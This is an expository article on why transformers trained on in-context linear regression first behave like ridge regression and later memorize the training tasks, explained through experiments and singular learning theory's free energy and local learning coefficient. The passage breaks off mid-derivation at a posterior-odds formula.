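# Why transformers trained on in-context regression generalize first and memorize later: the singular learning theory account

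## In-context linear regression and its two solutions

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. For example, a language model can be given three English words with their French translations and then translate a fourth. The model is usually a transformer, the neural network architecture behind current language models, which predicts each element of a sequence from the ones before it. The ability develops from training on prediction alone, which leaves open what procedure the network applies to the examples and whether further training keeps or replaces it.

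In-context learning is hard to study in natural language because nobody can write down the best possible answer to a prompt. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and Liang (2022) studied it with simple functions instead. They trained transformers from scratch on lists of input-output pairs. On linear functions not seen in training, the networks' accuracy was comparable to that of least squares, the optimal method. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) found that the predictions of such networks closely matched those of gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares, depending on the depth of the network and the noise in the data.

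Those experiments gave the network a new function for every sequence. When the functions instead come from a limited set, the network can also do well by specializing to that set. Transformers trained this way often first behave like ridge regression, which works on any linear function, and later switch to the specialized solution. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian inference for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour, offers an explanation of the switch. Following that explanation requires the exact form of both solutions.

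### The data

A task is a vector t of D numbers. To build a sequence from it, the experimenter draws K input vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution and gives each input x the label y = t·x + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². The sequence is (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_K, y_K). At position k the network receives the k − 1 earlier pairs and the new input xₖ, and must predict yₖ. The training loss is the squared error averaged over all K positions, so each sequence contains K regression problems, with 0 to K − 1 examples. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), which applied singular learning theory to this setting, used D = 8, K = 16 and σ² = 0.125.

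Before training, the experimenter draws M tasks from a standard Gaussian and keeps them fixed. M is the task diversity. Each training sequence uses one of the M tasks, chosen with equal probability, with new inputs and noise, so the network never sees the same sequence twice. "Memorizing" here therefore means storing the M task vectors in some form. To test whether a network can handle other tasks, the experimenter draws new ones from the same Gaussian and measures the squared error on their sequences, called the out-of-distribution loss.

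### Two predictors from two priors

Squared error has a convenient property. Fix everything the network has read up to position k, and call it the context S. For any prediction f,

E[(f − yₖ)² | S] = (f − E[yₖ | S])² + Var(yₖ | S).

The second term does not depend on f, so the best prediction is the conditional mean E[yₖ | S]. Since yₖ is t·xₖ plus noise with mean zero, that mean equals t̂·xₖ, where t̂ is the average of t over its posterior distribution, meaning the distribution over tasks once the examples in the context have been taken into account. Bayes' rule gives the posterior: multiply the prior probability of each task by the likelihood of the labels under it. With Gaussian noise the likelihood of the earlier labels is proportional to

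exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − t·xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

with j running over the earlier pairs. Only the prior remains to choose, and the two solutions correspond to two choices.

If the prior is uniform over the M training tasks t₁, t₂ and so on, the posterior mean is a weighted average of those tasks:

t̂ = Σₘ wₘtₘ / Σₘ wₘ, with wₘ = exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − tₘ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

The discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE, averages over the training tasks, weighting each in proportion to how well it fits the context. As the noise shrinks to zero, the average approaches the single best-fitting task. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) uses this limiting form for data without label noise.

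If the prior is instead the standard Gaussian from which the M tasks originally came, prior times likelihood is the exponential of a quadratic in t:

exp(−|Y − Xt|² / 2σ² − |t|² / 2),

where the rows of X are the earlier inputs and Y holds their labels. Completing the square shows that this is a Gaussian in t, with mean

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY.

That is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large estimates. The strength of the penalty is the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance, which is σ² here because the prior variance is 1. With no examples the estimate is zero, and with few or noisy examples it is pulled towards zero. The formula doesn't depend on the training tasks, so ridge is the same function for every M.

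The derivation also shows that dMMSE is the better predictor on the training distribution and ridge is better on fresh Gaussian tasks. Training sequences come from a uniform draw over M tasks, so dMMSE is the conditional mean for the training distribution. For every finite M, no predictor can therefore have lower expected training loss, and any other predictor's loss is higher by the average squared difference between its predictions and those of dMMSE. On fresh Gaussian tasks, ridge is the conditional mean, so dMMSE has the higher expected loss.

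The penalty shrinks as M grows. Dividing the numerator and the denominator of the dMMSE formula by M turns each into an average over M independent Gaussian draws. By the law of large numbers, these averages converge to integrals over the Gaussian prior, and the ratio of those integrals is the ridge estimate. For any fixed context, dMMSE therefore converges to ridge, and when M is large, ridge is close to optimal on the training data too. At any finite M, however, a network can still lower its training loss a little by specializing to the M training tasks. The convergence is also slow in eight dimensions, because dMMSE handles a new task well only if some training task lies near it.

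The gap between the two estimates also depends on the position in the sequence. Given enough examples from a training task, both estimates converge to the true t. The prior matters while examples are scarce, especially when there are fewer of them than the D unknowns. If D = 8 and the context holds three pairs, the ridge estimate lies in the three directions that the inputs span and is zero in the other five, so on average its squared error is at least five eighths of the task's squared length. When the list of tasks is short, three noisy labels are usually enough for dMMSE to identify the right one. At the first position the gap is small again unless M is tiny. There, dMMSE gives the plain average of the M tasks and ridge gives zero, so the expected squared distance between them is D/M, or 0.5 for 16 tasks. Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks, whose losses varied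 most with M over the first five positions. They therefore regard scoring every position as an important design choice, since many regression algorithms give nearly the same answer at late positions.

### A worked example

In an example with one input dimension, the two training tasks are +1 and −1, and σ² = 0.125. The context contains a single pair, x = 1 and y = 0.6.

Task +1's prediction is off from the label by 0.4, so its weight is exp(−0.16 / 0.25), about 0.53. Task −1's prediction is off by 1.6, so its weight is exp(−2.56 / 0.25), about 0.00004. The odds are nearly 15,000 to 1 in favour of +1, so the dMMSE estimate is 1.00 to two decimals. In one dimension the ridge formula reduces to Σxⱼyⱼ / (Σxⱼ² + σ²), which gives 0.6 / 1.125, or about 0.53.

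If the sequence comes from the training data, its task is almost certainly +1. For a new input x = 1, dMMSE then predicts the label correctly, up to the noise, while ridge predicts 0.47 too low, a squared error of 0.22. Now suppose the sequence comes from a new task, 0.5. A label of 0.6 is ordinary for that task, since the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35. Each predictor gives the same output as before, because the context is the same, but the correct prediction is now 0.50. The squared error is 0.25 for dMMSE and about 0.001 for ridge.

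That particular label happened to favor ridge. Over many draws of the noise at x = 1, ridge's root-mean-square error on task 0.5 after one example is about 0.3, against about 0.6 for dMMSE. The gap on this task widens with more examples. After ten pairs at x = 1 whose labels average 0.5, ridge estimates 0.49, while dMMSE still estimates 1.00 and puts even more weight on the wrong task. If the ten labels average 1.0, as they would for task +1, ridge estimates 0.99 and dMMSE 1.00. A longer context brings the two estimates together on training tasks but does not improve dMMSE on a task outside its list.

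### The task diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) set up this comparison in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* and asked which predictor a transformer ends up resembling at each M. Their main network had eight layers and the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, with D = 8, up to 16 pairs per sequence and σ² = 0.25. The total was 128 million sequences at every M, so a network trained on 64 tasks saw about two million sequences per task, and one trained on 32,768 tasks saw about 3,900.

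Up to roughly 64 tasks, the trained networks behaved like dMMSE, performing near-optimally on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, their behavior moved away from dMMSE and closer to ridge on both training and new tasks. They then did much better than dMMSE on new tasks, but their training loss was above the attainable minimum.

If this gradual crossover were due to too little training, more sequences per task should push the network towards dMMSE at every M. Raventós and colleagues tested this by raising the number of sequences per step to 512 and then 1,024. Up to about 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra data did move the networks away from ridge. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks on, it moved them closer to ridge, although the list of tasks had not changed. This turning point, the task diversity threshold, was in the same place when they doubled the number of steps instead. The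 2023 paper defines the threshold by the direction in which extra data moves the network. A simpler definition, which suits later work, is the M above which trained transformers still behave like ridge when training ends. The two should agree in a long enough run, but a short run can leave a network looking like ridge below the threshold as the 2023 paper defines it.

The finding has several possible deflationary readings, and the paper deals with them fairly well:

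- Perhaps dMMSE has simply become ridge by that point. It has not, since at the threshold dMMSE is still significantly worse than ridge on new tasks.
- The network might store the task list in a blurred form. The experimenters replaced each training task with a small Gaussian cloud and tuned the width of the clouds for the best performance on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this smoothed dMMSE.
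- Under-training is harder to exclude. A smaller, four-layer network had its threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and four times as many steps did not shift it. Every run is finite, though, and these used a decaying learning rate, a caveat that the paper itself makes.

The "non-Bayesian" in the title refers to the network's behavior above the threshold. There, its predictions depart from those of the Bayesian predictor for its actual training distribution and match those of the Bayesian predictor for the wider distribution from which the training tasks were drawn.

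The threshold depends on the setup. In the same experiments, it rose from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ as D went from 8 to 32, and it fell with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Making the small network wider or deeper raised it. Carroll and colleagues replicated the effect in a two-layer network with 2.65 million parameters and found a far lower threshold. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended near dMMSE, those trained on 362 or more ended near ridge, and the runs with 182 and 256 tasks ended in between. They caution that their architecture is shallower and wider than the 2023 one, so the figures are not directly comparable. Theorists have since found a related transition in models simple enough to solve. Most of this work concerns a single attention layer without its usual nonlinearity. Bai and Huang (2026) review it in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* and derive exact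 training dynamics for such a layer. Researchers still disagree about why a threshold exists.

### Solutions that appear and then fade

The threshold describes the solution a network has at the end of training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning can also arise during training and later disappear. Their network read eight images of handwritten characters with their labels and had to label a ninth. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, and the context always included examples of the same kind as the ninth, so the network could either copy the label from the context or recall it from its parameters. To distinguish these two strategies, they tested the network on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only the context helps. Accuracy on that test rose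 and then fell, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study of the same setting had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak; most of the new runs lasted 50 million.

In regression, similarly, for a middle range of M below the threshold, the network approaches ridge early in training and then moves toward dMMSE. Carroll and colleagues call this transient ridge and credit *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) with the first observation. The pattern seems fairly general. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on regression, on classification and on guessing the contents of urns from the balls drawn. In all three settings they found the same two kinds of predictor, one with a prior over the training tasks and one with a prior over the distribution behind them, and the network could shift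 from the second to the first during training.

In Singh and colleagues' classification task, either strategy can label every training example correctly, so it is puzzling that the network switches from one to the other. The switch is harder to explain in regression, where the formulas show that dMMSE has a lower training loss than ridge at every finite M. A network trained to reduce that loss still arrives at ridge first, and often behaves much like ridge for thousands of steps before it leaves. If training favours accuracy, the network has a reason to leave ridge but no reason to arrive there. If training instead favours simple solutions, the network should reach ridge, which is simpler because it needs no list of tasks, and stay there.

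## How ridge-like behaviour appears and fades during training

Plotting a network's training loss and out-of-distribution loss is enough to see it start and later stop predicting like ridge. On training sequences, as shown above, the network's excess loss over dMMSE equals the average squared distance between their predictions. On fresh Gaussian tasks, its excess loss over ridge measures its distance from ridge in the same way. If the out-of-distribution loss falls to ridge's level and later rises, the network has come to predict like ridge and then moved away, even if its training loss fell the whole time.

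### Loss on new tasks falls and then rises

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* reports both curves for the eight-layer architecture and 500,000 training steps of Raventós and colleagues, at every power of two from M = 2 to M = 2²⁰. The curves fall into four groups:

- With 2 to 8 tasks, the out-of-distribution loss never improved on its starting value. It ended at dMMSE's level.
- With 16 to 64 tasks, it fell for a while, without ever getting as low as the loss on training tasks, and then rose to dMMSE's level.
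- With 128 to 2,048 tasks, it fell until it equalled the loss on training tasks. At that step the network agreed with ridge; for M = 256, it did so at every context length. The loss then rose, and when training ended the network was somewhere between ridge and dMMSE.
- With 4,096 tasks or more, it reached ridge's level and stayed there.

The paper calls the rise "forgetting". (Its main text files the 16-to-64 group under "no forgetting", but the fuller account in its appendix describes a clear fall and rise.)

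The boundary at 4,096 tasks probably depends on when training stopped. Using the same architecture, Raventós and colleagues found that extra data moved networks trained on up to about 16,384 tasks away from ridge. A network trained on 8,192 tasks may therefore appear to have converged to ridge after 500,000 steps but move away from it in a longer run.

The effect is robust. It appeared in networks of several sizes, and between 256 and 2,048 tasks the larger networks moved further from ridge. At M = 128, it appeared with 3, 8 and 16 input dimensions and grew with the dimension, with the signal-to-noise ratio held fixed. It also appeared in harder regression problems, where the function combines either sine waves or products of inputs.

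The paper speculates that the explanation is simplicity, which it does not measure. The Gaussian might be easier for the network to fit than a list of a few hundred task vectors drawn from it, because the Gaussian is smooth and the list contains a lot of arbitrary detail. A list of 2 to 8 tasks is simpler still, which would explain why those networks skipped ridge. The paper also suggests that a training distribution becomes less simple as M grows, which doesn't quite fit with its ranking of distributions of 4,096 or more tasks as simpler than those of 16 to 2,048. Perhaps it counts a very long list of Gaussian draws as simpler because the list starts to resemble the Gaussian itself. As Carroll and colleagues object, simplicity alone does not explain why the network later leaves ridge.

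Raventós and colleagues had already seen this turn away from ridge in their smaller, four-layer network, where they measured the distance to ridge directly. Well below the task diversity threshold, that distance fell to a minimum and then grew as the network approached dMMSE. The training step at which it reached the minimum grew roughly as M^0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks M about doubled it. Above 1,024 tasks this pattern no longer held, and the distance was still shrinking when training stopped after two million steps.

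Later experiments show the same order. In all three of their settings, Wurgaft and colleagues found that models memorized immediately at low task diversity, passed through the generalizing solution first at moderate diversity, and often kept generalizing at high diversity. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) trained twelve-layer transformers on 256 Gaussian tasks, adjusted to have zero mean and equal variance in every direction. These networks also approached ridge before they memorized. So did a random-feature network, a much simpler model that computes fixed random functions of the input and learns only how to combine them. Its error on new tasks started to rise again after roughly ten million training sequences. Transient ridge-like behaviour therefore doesn't require attention layers, or even a network that can learn new internal features,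 and any explanation that relies on the workings of transformers has to account for its appearance in this simpler model.

### A family of comparable networks

To make whole training runs easier to compare across values of M, Carroll and colleagues drew a single list of tasks t₁, t₂, t₃, … and gave each network the first M entries. Every larger list contains all the smaller ones, and every list contains t₁, which they call the root task. Their 24 networks covered values of M from 1 to 2¹⁵ (32,768), plus an "infinite" setting in which each sequence had a fresh Gaussian task.

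All 24 transformers started from the same random parameters. Each had two layers, four attention heads per layer and an internal width of 512, for a total of 2.65 million parameters. They trained on the data described earlier for 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each, about 154 million sequences in all. Training used Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, without weight decay. The learning rate, which scales every step, rose linearly from 0 to 0.003 over the first 50,000 steps and then stayed constant.

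Because the networks share a starting point and their task lists are nested, differences between them are hard to attribute to initialization or to a lucky choice of tasks for one value of M. But all 24 runs depend on that one starting point and one list. The paper gives a single random seed, so it offers no estimate of how much the results would vary with another.

### Joint trajectory principal component analysis

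A loss curve reduces a network's behaviour to one number per step. To see more of that behaviour, Carroll and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. Each point was one network at one moment in its training. Biologists had used the same technique to follow the motion of proteins.

The procedure runs each checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's parameters partway through training, on the same 512 sequences from the root task. The network makes 16 predictions per sequence, so each checkpoint becomes a point with 8,192 coordinates. Because the coordinates are predictions rather than parameters, two checkpoints with very different parameters can lie at nearly the same point.

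Each run had 2,203 checkpoints, one every 100 steps plus others spaced logarithmically to capture the rapid changes near the start. Stacking the predictions of every checkpoint from every network gives a matrix with about 53,000 rows and 8,192 columns. After subtracting each column's mean, the analysis finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Projecting the rows onto the first two directions turns each training run into a curve in a plane.

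Carroll and colleagues then computed the predictions of the ideal predictors, ridge and the dMMSE for each M, on the same 512 sequences and projected them into the same plane. They had not included these predictions in the matrix, so the method does not force the plane to separate ridge from dMMSE.

The second component still separates the dMMSE points from the ridge point as M grows, and during a run it follows the out-of-distribution loss. The predictions that contribute most to it are at positions 3, 4 and 5, where the network has seen two to four examples and the two solutions should differ clearly. The first component follows the loss on the root task and roughly tracks training progress.

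All 512 sequences come from a task that every finite-M network trained on, so the analysis covers behaviour that the out-of-distribution loss leaves out. A curve that bends towards ridge therefore means the network predicts like ridge even on a task it trained on, where dMMSE would do better on average.

### The path at each task diversity

At low M, the curves go directly to dMMSE. With 1, 2 or 4 tasks, the out-of-distribution loss was lowest within the first 40 steps, so almost all of training made the network worse on new tasks. With 6 or 8 tasks, this loss dipped partially.

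In networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards ridge's and then rose to dMMSE's. The more tasks a network was trained on, the closer it came to ridge before turning towards dMMSE. The networks with 182 and 256 tasks also turned, but stopped partway. Their training loss was still falling very slowly at the end, so they may simply have needed more training. Networks with 362 or more tasks approached ridge directly and did not turn away.

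Carroll and colleagues define the critical time as the training step with the lowest out-of-distribution loss. The table lists this step for some of the networks, along with the learning rate at that point, calculated from the training schedule.

| Tasks (M) | Critical time (steps) | Learning rate, share of maximum | Behaviour at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,860 | 4% | dMMSE |
| 16 | 2,570 | 5% | dMMSE |
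| 46 | 3,300 | 7% | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | 18% | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | 29% | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | 59% | in between |
| 362 | 28,300 | 57% | ridge |
| 724 | 39,900 | 80% | ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | 100% | ridge |

Up to 256 tasks, the critical time rises with M, but unevenly. Increasing M from 16 to 46 raises the critical time by less than a third, while increasing it from 46 to 64 nearly triples it. Each value of M was run only once, so that jump could be specific to the seed. The networks trained on 362 and 724 tasks ended near ridge, so any rise after the minimum must have been slight, and their critical times do not mark a real departure from ridge.

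Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with three smaller two-layer networks, one of width 256 and two of width 128, one of which had a single attention head. All three went through the same sequence, and the critical time increased with M over the range where transient ridge occurred. The task diversity threshold was slightly lower in the smaller networks. In the main network, as M increased, the estimated complexity of the memorizing solution rose above that of ridge at about the M where transience first appeared, as the singular learning theory account requires.

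### Limits of the trajectory analysis

The two plotted components account for only 27.5% of the variance in the networks' predictions, so the plot leaves out most of what changed during training or differed between networks. Two points that look close in the plot can be far apart in the full space. Carroll and colleagues also measured each network's distance to ridge and to dMMSE on the root-task sequences without projection, which avoids this problem.

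A more awkward problem is that principal component analysis can produce a turning point from noise. In a long random walk of T steps through a space of many dimensions, the coordinate along the jth principal component at step s is roughly proportional to cos(πjs/T). The first coordinate therefore follows half a cosine wave, moving steadily from one end to the other, while the second follows a full wave, going down and coming back up. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola with its turning point halfway through the walk. A network that approached ridge and then left it would produce much the same plot.

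Carroll and colleagues discuss this and say they trust the turning points only because they match the out-of-distribution loss. That loss is computed on different sequences without any projection, and its minima coincide with the turns in the second component. The match seems sufficient to measure the timing, but it also means that most of the evidence for transient ridge comes from the loss curves. The trajectories add a view of behaviour on a training task and show the path gradually bending as M grows.

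The shape of the curves depends somewhat on the choice of checkpoints. The logarithmically spaced checkpoints alone give nearly the same curves as the full set, but the evenly spaced ones alone give noticeably different curves, because late training then dominates the variance. The number of sequences matters much less, and 16 sequences give curves similar to those from 512.

### Critical times and the learning-rate warm-up

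Every critical time in the table up to M = 724 falls within the first 50,000 steps, while the learning rate was still rising. All the networks that turned away from ridge began to do so during this warm-up.

Steps early in the warm-up move the parameters much less than later ones. Because Adam makes the size of a step roughly proportional to the learning rate, the sum of the learning rates up to step s is a crude measure of training progress. During the warm-up, this sum grows as s² and equals s²/100,000 in units of steps at the full rate. The critical time is therefore about 66 full-rate steps for 16 tasks and about 8,800 for 256 tasks. By this measure, the network with 256 tasks took more than 130 times as long to reach its minimum, compared with 12 times as long in ordinary steps.

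Training time can be measured by examples seen or by steps weighted by learning rate, and neither measure is obviously right. The Bayesian theory counts examples, and each step supplies 1,024 of them whatever the learning rate, but the learning rate limits how fast the parameters can respond. By both measures, the turn away from ridge-like behaviour comes later as M grows from 16 to 256, but the critical times don't establish a precise law for how much later.

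The warm-up is unlikely to cause transient ridge. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* compared several learning rates at M = 128, with and without a schedule. Out-of-distribution loss rose in every setting, though the size and shape of the rise varied.

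## The free energy formula and what it predicts for ridge and memorization

A tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity could explain why a network reaches ridge and later leaves it, if the balance shifted from simplicity towards accuracy during training. Researchers have seen this kind of progression in several simpler systems, such as deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. But each analysis defined complexity differently, and Carroll and colleagues know of no result for deep learning in general that establishes which definition to use or how the balance should shift. They therefore turned to Bayesian statistics, where singular learning theory, developed mainly by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, provides both a definition of complexity and an account of how the balance shifts.

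### A posterior over parameters

This theory applies Bayesian inference to the network's whole parameter vector w, with n training sequences as the data. Ridge and dMMSE come from a different Bayesian inference, in which the unknown is a task t and the data are the pairs in a single sequence.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior density over parameters after n sequences is proportional to exp(−n·Lₙ(w))·φ(w), where φ(w) is the prior and Lₙ(w) is the average loss on those sequences. Strictly, the loss must be the negative log-likelihood, which for Gaussian noise is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. With 16 positions per sequence and σ² = 0.125, as in Carroll and colleagues' data, the multiplier is 16 / (2 × 0.125) = 64. This multiplier affects how soon the posterior moves from one solution to another but not which solution comes first.

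The posterior probability of a region U of parameter space is proportional to its marginal likelihood,

Z(U) = ∫ exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, integrated over U,

and the free energy of U is −log Z(U), with natural logarithms throughout. A region can have a low free energy because its best parameters have a very low loss, or because it contains a large volume of parameters that are nearly as good as its best. Singular learning theory works out how much the second effect contributes.

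### Why neural networks are singular

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. That matrix measures how much the predicted distribution changes when the parameters move slightly, so the second condition means that a small move in any direction has a first-order effect on the predictions. A model that fails either condition is singular.

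Neural networks satisfy neither condition. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves the function unchanged. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. In a transformer, attention scores depend only on products of query and key vectors, so an invertible linear change to the keys can be cancelled by the inverse change to the queries. In an attention head with 128-dimensional queries and keys, this alone gives 128² = 16,384 directions in which the parameters can move without altering any prediction. Lakkapragada (2025) identifies this lack of a unique parameter for each function as a key reason classical statistical theory often fails to explain the success of neural networks, in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*.

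A two-parameter network is enough to show the geometry. Let f(x) = a·b·x, where x has variance 1, and suppose the correct output is always zero. The mean squared error is a²b², which is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best parameters form two crossing lines instead of a single point.

The classical measure of complexity is half the number of parameters. In a regular model with d parameters, the loss near its minimum is approximately the quadratic wᵀHw/2, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The integral of exp(−n·wᵀHw/2) is (2π/n)^(d/2) / √det H. The negative logarithm of this integral contains the term (d/2)·log n, so each parameter adds ½ log n to the free energy. This term is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between statistical models. In a singular model, det H can be zero at the minimum, in which case the formula for the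 integral divides by zero.

Half the parameter count also gives the wrong answer, because it charges for directions that make no difference. For Carroll and colleagues' network it would be 1.3 million for every solution, so it could not distinguish ridge from dMMSE at all. One repair is to count only the directions in which the loss curves upward. This works when the remaining directions are truly free. But at the point where the two lines cross, every second derivative of a²b² is zero, so the repaired count gives a complexity of zero, even though the loss rises along most directions. The blog post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* uses this kind of failure to argue for a measure based on volume. (RLCT stands for real log canonical threshold, the name for the same quantity in algebraic geometry.)

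### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) define that measure for a single trained network in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Take a local minimum w* of the expected loss L, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is less than L(w*) + ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), the integer m is the multiplicity, which is 1 in the simplest cases, and c is a constant. When λ is small, many nearby parameters remain acceptable as the tolerance tightens. Specifying an acceptable parameter takes about λ more bits each time the tolerance is halved.

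For a single parameter with loss w², the loss is below ε when |w| < √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. For loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 long and the second is 0.2 long.

For w₁²w₂², restrict both parameters to the range from −1 to 1. The condition is |w₁w₂| < √ε. Where |w₂| is below √ε, every w₁ qualifies; elsewhere |w₁| must be below √ε/|w₂|. Adding up the area gives

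V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε).

The LLC is therefore 1/2, with multiplicity 2. The logarithm comes from the extra low-loss area near the point where the two lines of minima cross. At ε = 0.0001 the area is 0.22, compared with 0.04 for the loss w₁², which doesn't depend on w₂.

In a regular model with d parameters, suitable coordinates turn the loss near the minimum into w₁² + … + w_d². The acceptable parameters then form a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so the LLC is d/2, which matches the classical count. Different curvatures stretch the ball into an ellipsoid, which changes c but not the exponent.

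| Loss near the minimum | Volume with loss below ε | LLC | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ free | 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 4ε^(1/2) + 2ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | about 8ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁² + … + w_d² | constant × ε^(d/2) | d/2 | 1 |

The same rule gives the LLC in all of these cases. Suppose that in some coordinates u the loss is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)·…, and that the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by |u₁|^h₁·|u₂|^h₂·…. The LLC is then the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and the multiplicity is the number of coordinates that attain it. The sum w₁² + w₂² is not a product, but substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns it into u₁²(1 + u₂²). The factor 1 + u₂² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the LLC. The substitution multiplies volumes by |u₁|, so h₁ = 1 and k₁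 = 1, and the LLC is 2/2 = 1, half the number of parameters. Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem in algebraic geometry, guarantees that suitable coordinates exist whenever the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals its own power series near each point. Researchers can rarely find these coordinates by hand for real networks, so they estimate the LLC by sampling.

Two properties of the LLC matter for comparing ridge with dMMSE. It doesn't depend on how the network is parameterized, because any smooth, invertible change of variables distorts volumes by a bounded factor, which doesn't change the exponent. Measures based on curvature do depend on the parameterization. The LLC also stays the same when the loss is multiplied by a constant, such as the 64 above.

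Second, the LLC measures how hard a function is for a particular architecture to implement, which need not match any ordinary idea of simplicity. Lau and colleagues illustrate this, partly in reply to a critique of the theory by Skalse, with a model that has one parameter between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x).

Let f₁ be the identity function and f₂ a random lookup table. If the correct function is the table, the loss near w = 0 grows as w¹⁶, so the LLC is 1/16. If it is the identity, the loss near w = 1 grows quadratically, so the LLC is 1/2. The lookup table is therefore the simpler solution in this model. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived, but it shows that we cannot assume ridge has the lower LLC just because it needs no list of tasks. We have to measure the LLC in a given transformer to find out.

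### How volume turns into λ log n

The link between volume and free energy is easiest to see with one parameter and loss w^(2k), on the range from −1 to 1 with a flat prior. The marginal likelihood is then, up to a constant,

Z = ∫ exp(−n·w^(2k)) dw.

Substituting u = n^(1/2k)·w removes n from the exponential and puts a factor n^(−1/2k) in front:

Z = n^(−1/2k) ∫ exp(−u^(2k)) du.

The limits of the new integral widen as n grows, but its value soon settles at a constant C, because the integrand is tiny away from zero. Therefore

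−log Z ≈ (1/2k)·log n − log C.

The coefficient of log n is 1/(2k), which is the LLC of w^(2k). At n = 10,000, the integral is about 0.018 for w² and 0.18 for w⁴. The two minima have the same loss, but the flatter one, w⁴, has about ten times the marginal likelihood.

The same argument works for any minimum. The factor exp(−n·loss) is close to 1 where the excess loss is well below 1/n and close to 0 where it is well above, so the integral is roughly V(1/n), the volume of parameters within 1/n of the minimum loss. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, then V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ·log n plus a constant. For w₁²w₂², the volume has an extra logarithmic factor, so the free energy is ½ log n − log log n plus a constant.

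If the loss at the minimum is L(w*) instead of zero, the integral gains a factor exp(−n·L(w*)), which adds n·L(w*) to the free energy.

### Watanabe's expansion

With real data, the loss in the exponent is the average over n random examples, which fluctuates around its expected value. Watanabe proved that the result survives. For a region U around a solution u,

free energy of U = n·Lₙ(u) + λ(u)·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

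The first term measures fit and the second complexity. The prior contributes only to the remainder, as long as it is positive at u.

The theorem requires several conditions:

- The solution u is a local minimum of the expected loss, and no parameter in U has a lower loss. Among parameters in U with the same loss as u, none has a lower LLC.
- The parameter space is bounded, and the log-likelihood is an analytic function of the parameters.
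- All the best parameters in U make the same predictions. In addition, when a parameter's log-likelihood is compared with that of the best ones, the average shortfall is at least a fixed multiple of the average squared difference. This condition, which statisticians call relatively finite variance, stops random fluctuations in the data from swamping real differences in loss.

The third condition holds automatically if the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly. Ridge does not match the training distribution at any finite M, so the condition is an extra assumption for the ridge region. Lau and colleagues note that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that many can be relaxed case by case.

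The expansion is also asymptotic. It becomes accurate as n grows, but the theorem doesn't give the n needed for a given network.

### Two regions of one model

Statisticians have long used free energy to choose between separate models, and Watanabe's expansion allows the same comparison between regions of a single model's parameter space. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) calls the regions where posterior probability concentrates "internal models". In internal model selection, the posterior shifts from one such region to another as n increases.

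Suppose that one region surrounds a ridge solution and another surrounds a dMMSE solution. Write a for the loss gap, the loss of ridge minus the loss of dMMSE, and b for the LLC gap, the LLC of dMMSE minus the LLC of ridge. Subtracting one free energy from the other, and assuming for now that the lower-order terms cancel, gives the log of the posterior odds:

log [P(ridge region) / P(dMMSE region)] = b·log n − a·n.

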